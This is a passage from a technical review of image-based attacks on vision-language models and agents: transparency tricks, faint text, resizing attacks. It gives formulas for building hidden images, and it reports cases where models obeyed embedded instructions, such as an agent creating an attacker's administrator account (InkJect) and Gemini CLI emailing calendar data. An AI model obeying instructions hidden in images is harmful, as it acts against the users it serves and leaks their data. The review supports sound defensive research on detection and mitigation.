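All 40 images were perturbed, although participants were told that half were not. The shares therefore had to average 50%, so they rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect them. The ranking still shows that the pattern of a change matters as well as its size, because SSA-CWA changed the pixels slightly more than AnyAttack but people picked it far less often.

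Whether a change is visible also depends on the target model. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), visible artefacts appear when an attack has to reliably fool networks hardened against adversarial perturbations.

### Do small perturbations also influence people?

Adversarial examples became famous because they seemed to affect only machines. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the same perturbations also bias human choices.

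Their first experiment, originally published in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), used a large budget, letting each pixel value change by up to 32 steps. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as dog and cat. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation pushed networks towards the wrong label than when the researchers had flipped the same perturbation upside down, which largely removes its effect on networks. But a perturbation this large may simply have covered details that people needed.

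Three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, avoided this problem. Participants could look for as long as they liked at two versions of the same picture, both altered, with a budget of 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. In the most informative experiment, one copy of a picture of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted copy.

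In all three experiments, people chose the network-favoured image more often than chance, by an average of 3 to 7 percentage points. In the cat-and-truck experiment, at a budget of 2 steps, people chose it in 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers had not used to build the perturbations chose it in 85.3%. People were also more likely to favour perturbations built on transformers, the type of network in most VLM encoders, than those built on older convolutional networks. The transformer perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely.

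The changes therefore affect people as well as machines, but the effect on people is only 2 percentage points above chance, compared with 35 for the network. When people named what a single image showed, they made few mistakes even at 16 steps. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets a much stricter standard for a human adversarial example: a small change must make someone see an arbitrary picture, such as one of bananas, as a different, chosen object, such as a crocodile. None of these experiments produced an effect close to that.

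If participants had been entirely unable to tell the two copies apart, their choices would have averaged 50% rather than 52%. A 2-step perturbation therefore had some influence on their choices, even if they would have dismissed it as noise. A change can affect a careful comparison and still go unnoticed in ordinary use.

### Hard cases

If an agent collects pictures from web pages overnight and nobody looks at them, every change goes unnoticed, even a sentence in large black letters that anyone could read if they opened the file. AgentHijack, an attack on agents that operate a computer, uses patches that change pixel values by up to 32 steps, and their visibility matters little if nobody is watching the screen.

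In a tool that shows no preview, such as Gemini CLI, the user may inspect the full-size picture carefully and still miss the attack. A person could see it in the model view but not in the presentation view. The PSNR between the original and altered files would not reveal this difference, because it does not compare the two views. The result of a test with participants, such as the one Xia and Chen ran for AlphaDog, also depends on which view the participants see.

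A change may also be visible only when someone enlarges the image. In Veerabadran and colleagues' laboratory, an image 256 pixels wide filled 15.24 cm of a screen 61 cm away, so each pixel covered about 3.4 arcminutes of the viewer's field of vision (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). A person with normal eyesight can resolve detail of about 1 arcminute. On a phone with 400 pixels per inch, held at 30 cm and showing the image at its original size, each pixel covers only 0.7 arcminutes. Grain one pixel wide could therefore be visible in the laboratory but too fine to see on the phone until the user zooms in.

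The same change to an image can be perceptible in one situation and imperceptible in another, depending on the display, the viewing distance, the task and whether the viewer has the original to compare. The main exception is a perturbation too small to change any displayed value, which Zhou and Firestone note is common in research. No one could see it on that display under any conditions, but an attacker who has to send an ordinary 8-bit image cannot use it, because saving the file rounds it away.

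Most attackers do not need a change to be undetectable, only to go unnoticed long enough for the attack to work. Whether anyone notices in time depends partly on the product's designers, who decide whether a person sees the image at all, in which view, at what size, and whether before or after the agent acts.

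## Hiding content with transparency and faint text

An attacker can hide a second picture or an instruction in an image without accessing the model or calculating a perturbation. With transparency, the viewer displays a different picture from the one stored in the colour channels. With faint text, the person and the model receive the same pixel values, but the letters differ so little from their background that the person overlooks them.

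### How one file holds two pictures

The alpha channel gives each pixel an opacity α between 0 (fully transparent) and 1 (fully opaque), which sets the proportions in which a viewer blends the stored colour with the background:

shown value = α × stored value + (1 − α) × background

Suppose a dark grey pixel has a stored value of 50 and an opacity (α) of 0.268. On a white page (255), an image viewer displays it as 0.268 × 50 + 0.732 × 255 ≈ 200, a light grey. A model whose preprocessing discards the alpha channel receives the stored value of 50.

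To hide a whole picture, the attacker stores it in the colour channels and chooses α for each pixel so that a person sees a harmless picture instead. On white, solving the formula for α gives

α = (255 − shown value) / (255 − stored value)

The attacker does one such calculation per pixel and doesn't need any output from the model. Xia and Chen generated their 256-by-256-pixel AlphaDog images in about 13 milliseconds each on an ordinary laptop.

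Because α cannot exceed 1, the visible picture, shown on white, must be at least as light as the hidden one at every pixel. Where it is darker, the software caps α at 1 and the hidden picture shows through. Xia and Chen avoid this by compressing the hidden picture into the darkest fifth of the brightness range and the visible picture into the rest. The visible picture then contains no true black, which someone could notice by comparing it with the original.

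On a black background the limit reverses, and the visible picture has to be at least as dark as the hidden one. The background term is zero, so α equals the shown value divided by the stored value.

Colour is harder because a pixel has three colour values but only one α. On white, the same α has to satisfy three equations, one for each channel c:

255 − shown_c = α × (255 − stored_c)

α scales all three distances from white by the same factor. A stored grey has three equal distances, so it can appear as a lighter grey but never as red or blue. To show a pink pixel, the attacker would have to store a stronger pink, which would then also appear in the model view. This confines the attack to grey pictures and grey areas of colour pictures, but those include X-rays, black-and-white documents and parts of many road signs. In one of Xia and Chen's examples, a colour street scene contained a speed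 limit sign that people saw as 20 and ChatGPT-4 read as 75.

### The attacker has to guess the background

According to Xia and Chen, the major web browsers show transparent images on white, while Mac Preview uses a mid-grey of 150 and Windows 10 Photos a dark grey of 64. An image made for white looks different in those programs. The table follows two pixels that both appear as 200 on white, one hiding a stored value of 0 and the other a stored value of 50:

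| Background | Pixel hiding 0 | Pixel hiding 50 |
|---|---|---|
| White (255) | 200 | 200 |
| Mac Preview (150) | 118 | 123 |
| Windows 10 Photos (64) | 50 | 60 |
| Black (0) | 0 | 13 |

On a grey background, the whole picture darkens and the hidden one leaves a faint trace. The trace is weaker when the hidden picture is dark, which is another reason to keep it in the lowest fifth of the range. On a black background, all the light comes from the stored values, so viewing the image there can expose the hidden picture.

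Xia and Chen report that the mean squared error between the display on white and the display on grey stayed below 0.08, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and take this to confirm that the attack remains hidden. But an error of 0.08 corresponds to a typical change of 72 steps out of 255, or a PSNR of only 11 dB. Much of that change may be harmless darkening, so the error does not measure whether people can see the trace.

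An image that uses transparency to hide content must look different on white and black backgrounds. A pixel with opacity α is brighter on white than on black by (1 − α) × 255. This difference is zero only if the pixel is fully opaque, in which case it can't hide anything. Xia and Chen name iPhone Photos as the only real application in which the attack may fail for this reason.

### What the tests found

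*Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2024) demonstrated the method on two commercial chatbots before AlphaDog appeared. GPT-4 Vision described a falling share price where a person saw a rising one. Google's Gemini described a mushroom cloud where a person saw a satellite picture of a freeway.

The method also worked for instructions. Noever and McKee used text hidden behind a portrait of Thomas Edison to instruct GPT-4 Vision to ignore the portrait and do something else, and the model complied. In another example, the model refused a request to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. These are individual demonstrations, and Noever and McKee give no success rates for the two chatbots.

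For AlphaDog, Xia and Chen made 6,500 images and examined 100 image-recognition systems, 80 open-source and 20 commercial. An attack succeeded if the system recognised the hidden picture instead of the visible one. On the 98 systems that discarded the alpha channel, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in every file format the system accepted. All the systems accepted PNG, but many rejected formats such as SVG or TIFF with an error message.

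That 100% is not comparable with the success rate of an adversarial perturbation, which has to make a model misjudge the picture it receives. Here the model correctly answers "dog" when it receives an ordinary picture of a dog, so the result mainly reflects the preprocessing.

Xia and Chen also showed images to 20 people from a US university campus. All named the visible picture and none noticed anything wrong. This supports the claim that the attack goes unnoticed, but in a group this small, there would be a 5% chance of nobody noticing even if 14% of people in general would. The test also used images made for a white background, so it does not cover the traces that appear on grey.

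Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, extended the attack to video. Several video formats, including WebM and animated PNG, support transparency, but the common MP4 format does not. Most of the players they checked show video on a black background, so their visible videos had to be darker than the hidden ones. They scaled the visible video's brightness to the lowest 40% of the range.

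Their results depend on what counts as success:

- Five object detectors, programs that draw boxes around cars and pedestrians, processed ten combined driving videos. Success meant that the boxes matched the hidden video better than any of the 20 other candidates. All ten videos succeeded on all five detectors.
- Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos to labels, processed 6,660 combined videos. It ranked the hidden video's label first in 71.56% of cases and among the top five in 90.68%. It ranked the visible video's label first in only 0.06%.
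- Gemini 2.0 Flash described the hidden video in all three examples that the paper presents.

The paper's abstract reports a 100% success rate "across all scenarios", which does not match the Open-VCLIP results. Even so, the model almost certainly received the hidden video, because it almost never chose the visible one. Some of the 28% of cases that failed may be ordinary labelling mistakes, since the hidden videos were grey and had reduced contrast.

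### Which systems discard transparency

Xia and Chen read the source code of the 80 open-source systems. Many used OpenCV, an image library that by default returns only the three colour channels. Other libraries, such as Pillow, can load the alpha channel, but programmers usually discard it because the models expect three channels.

Only two of the 20 commercial systems blended the image with a background before processing it, and both were Google's. Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, used a black background, and the Cloud Vision service used a white one. Google's Gemini Pro Vision interface discarded the transparency channel instead.

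These findings do not show how the models on sale in late 2026 handle transparency. The most recent finding concerns Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem. To test a particular service, Xia and Chen suggest that a developer upload a fully transparent image whose stored colour is red and ask the model what colour it is. If the model answers "red", the service discards the alpha channel. If it answers "white" or "black", the service blends the image with that colour.

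Software can blend the image with a background before the model receives it, as the two Google services show. Noever and McKee were therefore too pessimistic in thinking that a repair would require retraining the models and changing their architecture. Yi and colleagues recommend the same step for video, against a black background, because most players use one.

Blending alone does not close the gap if the person's viewer uses a different background. Subtracting one display formula from the other gives

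model's value − person's value = (1 − α) × (model's background − viewer's background)

The difference disappears for every pixel only if the two backgrounds are the same. Xia and Chen also used a version of this equation to build attack images for services that blend with black or white. The safest approach is to blend the image once, when it arrives, and use that opaque copy for both the model and the user's screen. A product that never needs transparency, such as one that reads photographs of receipts, could reject images with transparent pixels.

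Xia and Chen also propose a detector, based on the limit derived above, which forces the hidden and visible pictures into separate brightness ranges. The detector removes the alpha channel to recover the hidden picture, then blends the file with each of the 256 possible grey backgrounds. For each background, it measures how much the two pictures' brightness distributions overlap, and it flags the file if any overlap is below 5%. In the test, it flagged all 1,000 attack images and none of 1,000 ordinary PNGs.

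An attacker could try to evade the detector by letting the brightness ranges overlap, but this starts to reveal the hidden picture. In Xia and Chen's example of a dog hidden behind a cat, the dog's silhouette was already visible at an overlap of 5%. Small hidden areas could be a bigger problem. If only a road sign in a colour photograph is transparent, the rest of the photograph is identical in both versions, so the two distributions overlap almost completely. A detector would have to examine the transparent area separately to catch the change.

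### Other mismatches within a file

The orientation field, which the loader in the image-generator study ignored by accident, can also make the two views differ. But rotating a picture doesn't change its content, so the field gives an attacker much less control than transparency does.

Animations offer more, because a person may see the first frame, the only one that Claude uses, for just a fraction of a second.

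Text in an image's metadata can affect the model only if the application passes it on. Anthropic and OpenAI do not pass it on, but *AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026), a Taiwanese tutorial on AI security, points out that some applications send the file name and description fields to the model along with the picture. The tutorial also warns that an application may extract a PDF's text without its colour or position, so the model reads words that do not stand out on the page. In both cases the instruction reaches the model as ordinary text, which a text filter can examine.

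### Text too faint to notice

Faint text works even when the viewer and the model's preprocessing render an image identically. Vivian recounts an early example from October 2023, when Riley Goodside gave a chatbot an apparently blank white image. It contained an instruction in white lettering, which the chatbot followed by mentioning a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. The letters must differ from the background to be readable, but a difference of a few steps in pixel value is enough.

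Letters with a pixel value of 250 on a white page (255) differ from it by 5 steps and, on a standard screen, give off about 4% less light. Letters with a value of 5 on black are even harder to see, since they add only about 0.15% of the screen's full brightness. The encoder receives a 5-step difference in both cases, and on an otherwise uniform page the letters are the only detail.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested both combinations in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*. They asked models to repeat the instruction in the image and counted only an exact match as success. Most models still read the text at high rates.

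Cheng and colleagues separately tested whether models also follow such text. They asked ordinary questions about a picture, such as what object it showed, while text in the picture gave an instruction to answer with a particular word. The attack succeeded if the model answered with exactly that word. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so in 90.3% of cases when the text was fully opaque and in 49.0% when its opacity was 25%. For LLaVA-v1.6-72B, the rate fell from 68.8% to 24.7%. Several smaller models almost never followed the instruction, even though small models were good at reading the text.

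The study describes text at 25% opacity as nearly imperceptible, but that depends on the text's colour. The display formula gives black letters at this opacity a value of 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 255 ≈ 191 on white, which most people could read easily. The 49.0% therefore does not measure how often the model would obey text that people overlook.

Text is harder to hide in photographs than on blank pages because a photograph's brightness varies. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (March 2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues placed instructions in everyday photographs and gave the images to GPT-4-turbo. Their software searched for large, even surfaces, such as a wall or a pavement, and coloured the letters to match. An attack succeeded if the model produced the output the attacker wanted instead of describing the photograph.

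| Colour of the letters | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Neon purple, plainly visible | 100% |
| One colour for all letters, 20 steps brighter than the surface's average | 64% |
| One colour for all letters, 15 steps brighter | 52% |
| One colour for all letters, equal to the surface's average | 18% |
| A separate colour for each letter, based on the pixels behind it | 25% |
| Each pixel brightened individually | 10% |

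Letters in the surface's average colour still worked 18% of the time, probably because a real surface has some texture and a flat letter interrupts it. Brightening each pixel individually keeps the texture inside the letter, which makes the letter harder for people to see but also harder for the model to read. In a test with purple letters, shrinking the letters by a third cut the success rate from 38% to 10%, and shrinking them by two thirds cut it to zero.

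The wording also affected the success rate. With the same colour and position, the rate rose from 41% to 64% when the researchers adapted the instruction to the objects in each photograph.

The 64% is hard to apply to a real product. The model received only the image, without a user's question that might have led it to ignore the hidden instruction. Nagaraja and colleagues describe their text as nearly invisible, but they did not test whether people could see it. Letters 20 steps brighter than an even wall might well be visible to someone who looks at the wall. GPT-4-turbo is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models behave.

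### InkJect

In July 2026, DeepKeep, a company that sells security software for AI systems, announced an attack called InkJect. Antipov (2026) describes the scenario in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab. A user asks an agent to set up a website from a public code repository. One of the repository's images contains a hidden instruction, and while the agent works through the files, it creates an extra administrator account with login details the attacker chose. The website works normally, so the user has no reason to look for the account.

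DeepKeep tested two versions of the image. One had white or nearly white text on a white background. In the other, DeepKeep rotated or distorted the text so that optical character recognition (OCR) software, which extracts text from images, returned nothing useful. People can see the distorted text, but it is meant to get past an automatic filter, and it works because a VLM can read some text that conventional OCR cannot. Cisco has also studied how to make text that people cannot read legible to models.

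According to Antipov, all four models that DeepKeep tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5) carried out the hidden instruction in both versions. DeepKeep says the models would have refused the same instructions as plain text. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that DeepKeep concluded that existing protections against text-based injection do not extend to image processing.

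DeepKeep's test is the clearest sign that faint text can make models from 2026 take an action instead of giving a wrong description. But the reports give neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so a model that complied once in fifty attempts would be listed alongside one that complied every time. DeepKeep also sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason not to rely on the result until other researchers repeat the test.

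### Screening for faint text

Many products use OCR to check images for suspicious text before the model receives them, and Nagaraja and colleagues recommend this. But InkJect's distorted lettering is designed to evade such filters, so a filter would have to recognize text at least as well as the model it protects.

Telling the model to ignore text in the image helps some models much more than others. When Cheng and colleagues added such an instruction, the success rate of attacks using fully visible text fell from 60.0% to 12.0% on GPT-4o but only from 66.5% to 50.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instruction is also useless when the user wants the model to read a document.

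Nagaraja and colleagues also suggest giving the main model a written description instead of the image. This removes the faint lettering from the main model's input, but another model has to write the description, and that model could follow the hidden instruction or copy it into the description.

Rounding the pixel values may be a simpler method, but it erases only some faint letters. With 16 grey levels spaced 17 steps apart, 250 and 255 round to the same value, as do 0 and 5. Letters 20 steps brighter than their background would still differ from it after rounding. An attacker who knew the levels could also choose a background just below a rounding boundary, so that letters one step brighter become 17 steps brighter.

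Increasing the contrast is more promising. If software stretches brightness values from 250 to 255 across the full scale, nearly white letters on a white background turn black, and both a person and an OCR program can read them. For a photograph, the software would have to adjust each small area separately. This would also bring out watermarks, pencil marks and the texture of scanned paper, so a product that blocked every image with faint marks would reject many harmless ones.

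## Hiding content that appears when the image is resized

An image-scaling attack uses text or a picture that appears only when software shrinks the image, whereas faint text is present at every size. The attacker hides the content by altering the pixels that the resizing method relies on most. The Gemini CLI attack worked this way.

### Sampling and aliasing

The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep some pixels and drop the rest. Trail of Bits compares this to copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by grabbing pieces of it at regular intervals. If the pattern changes faster than the hand can grab, the pieces form a different pattern. Under the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples fully capture a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Below that rate, different signals can produce the same samples, which is called aliasing.

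A white page of 512 by 512 pixels is divided into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, with one black pixel at the same position in every block. The page's average brightness is 63/64 × 255 ≈ 251, so a person sees a white page with a fine grid of dots. Software that shrinks the page to 64 by 64 pixels by keeping one pixel from each block produces a solid black image if it keeps the black pixels and a pure white one if it doesn't. An attacker who knows which pixel the software keeps can put dots only in the blocks that should turn dark, so that the small image shows letters.

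### How many pixels decide the result

Three resizing methods are common. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest source pixel. Bilinear resizing blends 2 by 2 source pixels and gives the closer ones more weight. Bicubic resizing blends 4 by 4 source pixels with weights from a cubic curve, so the four in the middle get most of the weight.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced image-scaling attacks to the small number of pixels that such methods use. For a square image, let β be the factor by which each side shrinks, and let σ be the width, in source pixels, of the window that the method examines for each new pixel. Then

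share of source pixels used ≤ (σ / β)²

In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues examined, the kernel width σ is 1 for nearest-neighbour, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic resizing, however far the image shrinks. Going from 512 to 64 pixels per side gives a scaling ratio β of 8, so nearest-neighbour resizing uses (1/8)² = 1/64 of the pixels, or 4,096 out of 262,144. An attacker can therefore control the whole resized image by changing under 2% of the original's pixels.

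The weights matter as well as the number of pixels. Suppose a new pixel y = Σ k_j · x_j has to change by D steps. The cheapest way, measured by the sum of squared changes, is to change each source pixel in proportion to its weight:

δ_j = D · k_j / Σ k_j²

The squared changes then add up to D² / Σ k_j². The table applies this formula to the 512-to-64 example, assuming that every new pixel must change by 100 steps and that no value is clipped at 0 or 255. The bicubic row uses OpenCV's weights.

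| Method | Source pixels behind each new pixel | Share of the image used | Highest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1.6% | 26 dB |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 4 | 6.3% | 20 dB |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 16 | 25% | 23 dB |
| Average of all pixels | 64 | 100% | 8 dB |

In this example, bicubic resizing is easier to attack than bilinear resizing, even though it uses four times as many pixels, because its four middle pixels each have a weight of about 0.35 instead of 0.25.

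Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in a block, prevents an attacker from hiding a picture by changing only a few of them. Each pixel in a 64-pixel block has a weight of 1/64, so to darken the resized pixel by 100 steps, the attacker has to darken the source pixels by 100 steps on average. This makes the hidden picture visible in the full-size image.

Pillow, another widely used image library, gets a similar effect by widening the window as the image shrinks. Its bilinear window is 2β pixels wide and its bicubic window 4β, so neighbouring windows overlap and every source pixel influences several new ones. Only its nearest-neighbour method copies single pixels.

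### The attack as a least-squares problem

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced the attack and showed how to calculate the altered image automatically. Given an original image x and a small target image t, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to ‖K(x + δ) − t‖∞ ≤ τ and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 255

K is the resizing weights, and ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes, so minimising it keeps the altered image close to the original. The first constraint requires the shrunken image to match the target to within τ steps at every pixel. The second keeps all values in the range an ordinary image file can store. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 1% of the range, or about 2.5 steps.

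Standard solvers can find the best solution to such a problem because resizing is linear and the quantity to minimise is a simple quadratic. The main obstacle is that a large photograph has millions of unknowns. However, common libraries resize an image horizontally and then vertically, so the attacker can split the problem into one small problem per column and then one per row.

The attacker has to know the resizing method and the final size, but not the model, because any model that receives the shrunken image receives the target picture. Making a model robust against adversarial perturbations therefore does not help, because the model correctly recognises a picture that the user never saw.

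The original image still has to suit the target. Xiao and colleagues point out that a black target hidden in a white original leaves dark dots that a person is likely to notice, as in the page of dots above. Shrinking the image only slightly also leaves too few unused pixels to hide the change.

### What the early experiments found

Xiao and colleagues made the attack's best-known image, a 672-by-224-pixel picture of a sheep that became a wolf when its width was reduced to 224 pixels. An image classifier built with the Caffe framework labelled the resized image "White Wolf".

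The researchers also attacked cloud services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent without knowing how they resized images. There were few plausible methods and sizes, so about 150 test images covered every combination. The researchers then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The three Chinese services gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer for all of them. Microsoft's service tagged over 60% as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. The three Chinese companies confirmed the problem and began working on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

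Quiring and colleagues tested whether people notice such images. They made attack images from 600 pairs of photographs, to be shrunk by factors between 2 and 10, and asked 36 people what they saw in a sample. Most of the images made to attack OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed when the factor exceeded 5. Participants always spotted the hidden picture in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because these attacks had to overwrite so much of the original. The attacks still changed the image the classifier received in at least 87% of cases.

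Quiring and colleagues also designed attacks against area scaling. These forced the classifier's answer every time, but the target picture was visible in all the altered images, which had average PSNRs of 8.6 and 6.7 dB. Choosing the original that most resembled the target picture raised the averages only to 16 and 12 dB, and the target picture was still visible.

With area scaling, the altered pixels still contribute a little to the average, so the shrunken image contains some noise and the classifier sometimes gets it wrong. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed a filter that runs before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizing method will use with the median of the neighbouring pixels that the method won't use. An attacker would have to change about half of the pixels in a neighbourhood to control its median. With this filter, the classifier gave its original answer for at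 least 99.6% of the attack images. When attackers adapted to the filter, rewriting even 20% of the pixels in each neighbourhood left obvious traces.

Quiring and colleagues' claim that their defence stops every variant of the attack holds only for attacks that try to hide a whole picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) combines resizing with an ordinary search for adversarial examples, and develops two techniques for getting around these defences. This kind of attacker only needs to change the shrunken image enough for the classifier to misjudge it, and a small change can survive a filter that would destroy a complete picture.

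Other researchers tried to detect altered images instead of repairing them. *Decamouflage* (2020) looks for changes after rescaling or filtering and reports more than 99% accuracy. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole picture, even when the attacker knew the method. Their detectors also performed well when the attack changed only a small part of the picture, as someone hiding a line of text would be more likely to do.

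Nobody had reported a real attack of this kind by August 2020, when TU Braunschweig (2020) announced its researchers' defence. Research until then had mostly been on image classifiers with small, fixed input sizes.

The attack is harder against current VLMs because their larger input limits mean that images are shrunk less. Shrinking a full-HD screenshot from 1920 to 1456 pixels in width, as standard-tier Claude models require, gives a factor of only 1.3. At that factor, even nearest-neighbour resizing would use more than half of the pixels, and a bilinear window two pixels wide would reach all of them. But the attacker chooses the size of the original. Against a model that takes 896 by 896 pixels, such as Gemma 3, a picture 4,480 pixels wide gives a factor of 5. Whether that is enough depends on the resizing method, which the developer chooses.

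### Trail of Bits and Gemini

In August 2025, Trail of Bits published work that used the attack to hide an instruction rather than to replace one object with another. The target was a system that could act on the instruction.

Besides Gemini CLI, Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website, the Gemini API (through a separate command-line tool), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI agent. These systems did not all resize images the same way. Libraries differ in how they smooth an image and align its pixels, even when their resizing methods have the same name, so Trail of Bits sent each system test patterns to identify its method, then built an image to match.

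The demonstration images had large dark areas. Trail of Bits slightly brightened the pixels that bicubic resizing weights most heavily, except where the letters were to appear. In the smaller image, the area around the letters turned red while the letters stayed black, so the text stood out far more than at full size. The technique worked best on bicubic resizing but also worked on some versions of bilinear resizing. Trail of Bits released its software, Anamorpher, as open source.

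The attack needed a second weakness to reach the calendar. Trail of Bits had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. Zapier's default configuration for this connection made Gemini CLI approve all of Zapier's tool calls automatically, so Gemini CLI emailed the calendar data without asking the user. If it had asked for confirmation, the user could have seen a request to send an email unrelated to the picture.

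Google's response is known only second-hand, through AllMind AI, a publisher of market news summaries. It reports that Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the product's default configuration, because a user first has to switch off a safeguard. This is consistent with Trail of Bits' report that the automatic approval came from Zapier's default configuration, not Gemini CLI's. The response is a fair answer to the theft of the calendar data, but it doesn't address the resizing, which also gave the model text that users could not see in products with no connection to Zapier.

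Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on real products in 2025 but did not report success rates or how many attempts each demonstration took. It believes many systems it did not test are also vulnerable.

Trail of Bits makes three recommendations:

- **Avoid shrinking images.** A developer can limit the size of uploads instead. Looking for the safest resizing method is not a robust alternative, in Trail of Bits' view, because methods beyond the three common ones are also open to attack.
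- **Show the user what the model receives.** If the software has to transform the image, it should display the result, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces.
- **Require confirmation for sensitive tool calls.** Text in an image should not be able to start one without the user's explicit consent. Trail of Bits considers this the strongest defence, since it also works against other forms of prompt injection.

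The first recommendation may be too strict about resizing. Quiring and colleagues found area scaling robust against every attack they could devise, and their formula lets a developer check a method's window in advance. However, a size limit is easier to verify, and developers do not always know which resizing library a service uses. A limit still fails if the service shrinks images that the developer's software has accepted at full size.

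### Chameleon

The attacks described so far calculate the altered image in advance. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) proposes adjusting it according to the model's answers. The software adds random noise to a large picture, shows it to the model and scores the attempt. The score rises if the attack succeeds and falls if the picture has changed a lot or the model's confidence in its answer is low. The software then modifies the noise and tries again, up to 50 times.

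Zeeshan and Satti tested two ways of modifying the noise on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials each. Hill climbing, which keeps a modification only if it improves the score, succeeded in 87 trials. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of 20 candidates, succeeded in 91.

These rates are weak evidence of an image-scaling attack. The paper defines success as any case in which "the injected prompt or adversarial goal was achieved". A second measure, the share of trials in which the model gave an unintended classification or response, has exactly the same values, so a trial could count as a success if noise made the model misdescribe the picture. The pictures were about 4,368 by 4,368 pixels, or over 57 million colour values. It is hard to see how the method could use a few dozen scores to arrange that many values into a readable instruction, and the published version does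 not use the resizing weights that Xiao and colleagues rely on to do this.

The attack's success rate stayed between 86% and 92% whether the software used nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic resizing. A simple explanation is, again, that resizing had little to do with it. Zeeshan and Satti instead take this to mean that the attack exploits something common to all resizing, which is a less simple explanation. They could have checked by giving the model the same noisy pictures without shrinking them, but they report no such test.

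The reported effort figures are also inconsistent. Hill climbing took 23.4 rounds on average, and each round requires an answer from the model, but the paper reports only 12.5 calls to the model per trial. At the stated 26 seconds per call, the average time of 127 seconds would allow about five calls. The genetic algorithm used 15.8 calls per trial, too few to score its population of 20 even once.

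According to the abstract, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for attacks without feedback, and reduced the accuracy of an agent's decisions by over 45%. The results section includes neither comparison, and the success rates listed there are higher than 84.5%.

Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible but did not test whether people could see them. The average distance between the original and altered images was 0.085 of the full range for hill climbing and 0.069 for the genetic algorithm, or about 22 and 18 steps out of 255. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiment, people who were looking for changes noticed perturbations of 8 steps more than 80% of the time. The noise may be harder to see when a picture this large is shrunk to fit the screen, but that would also need testing.

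Chameleon's test used only 20 images and one model. Feedback may well help an attacker, but the test does not establish that a resizing attack can succeed nine times out of ten.

### Instructions that survive averaging

Zhao and colleagues also use feedback, but to train an image generator. They call it "scale-induced semantic shift" when a model reports an instruction in an image only after the image has been shrunk.

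The generator draws a scene with a lot of fine detail, such as woven fabric, dense foliage or reptile scales, and the shapes of the letters guide where the scene is light or dark. Shrinking the image blurs away the fine detail but leaves the letters, because they are broad areas of brightness. Hybrid images, an older kind of optical illusion, use the same principle to show one thing from close up and another from a distance.

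To train the generator, Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, on 5,000 candidate images at 512 by 512 and at 64 by 64 pixels. They trained the generator further on the images for which the model's output included the instruction only at the smaller size, and repeated the process. For the final test, they combined 30 instructions with 10 scenes and ran four commercial models, none of them used in the training, on the 300 resulting images.

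The success rate was 62.67% on Qwen3.5-Plus, 60.33% on GPT-4o, 57.67% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.33% on Gemini 3 Flash. An existing generator for hiding shapes in pictures averaged 41.08% on the same test. The attack transferred to models from other companies even though the surrogate model was an older relative of Qwen3.5-Plus.

The average depended heavily on how far the image shrank:

| Size after shrinking from 512 × 512 | Average success rate |
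|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues present 64 pixels as a stress test and do not assume that deployed models shrink images this far. LLaVA-1.5 has one of the smallest input sizes among recent models, at 336 by 336. The attack's success rate at that size was only 5.60%, and some of those successes may come from ordinary variation, since a model may miss text on one run and report it on the next. An application that sends the model thumbnails would be more vulnerable.

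Asking each model directly what text, words or messages it could see also helped the attack. A model has less reason to look for writing when a user asks what kind of fabric is in the picture.

"Hidden" here means only that the model did not report the instruction when shown the full-size image. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people cannot see it. Squinting at the picture or stepping back from the screen blurs the texture much as resizing does, so a person might be able to read the text that way. For the same reason, a preview of the shrunken image would probably reveal the instruction.

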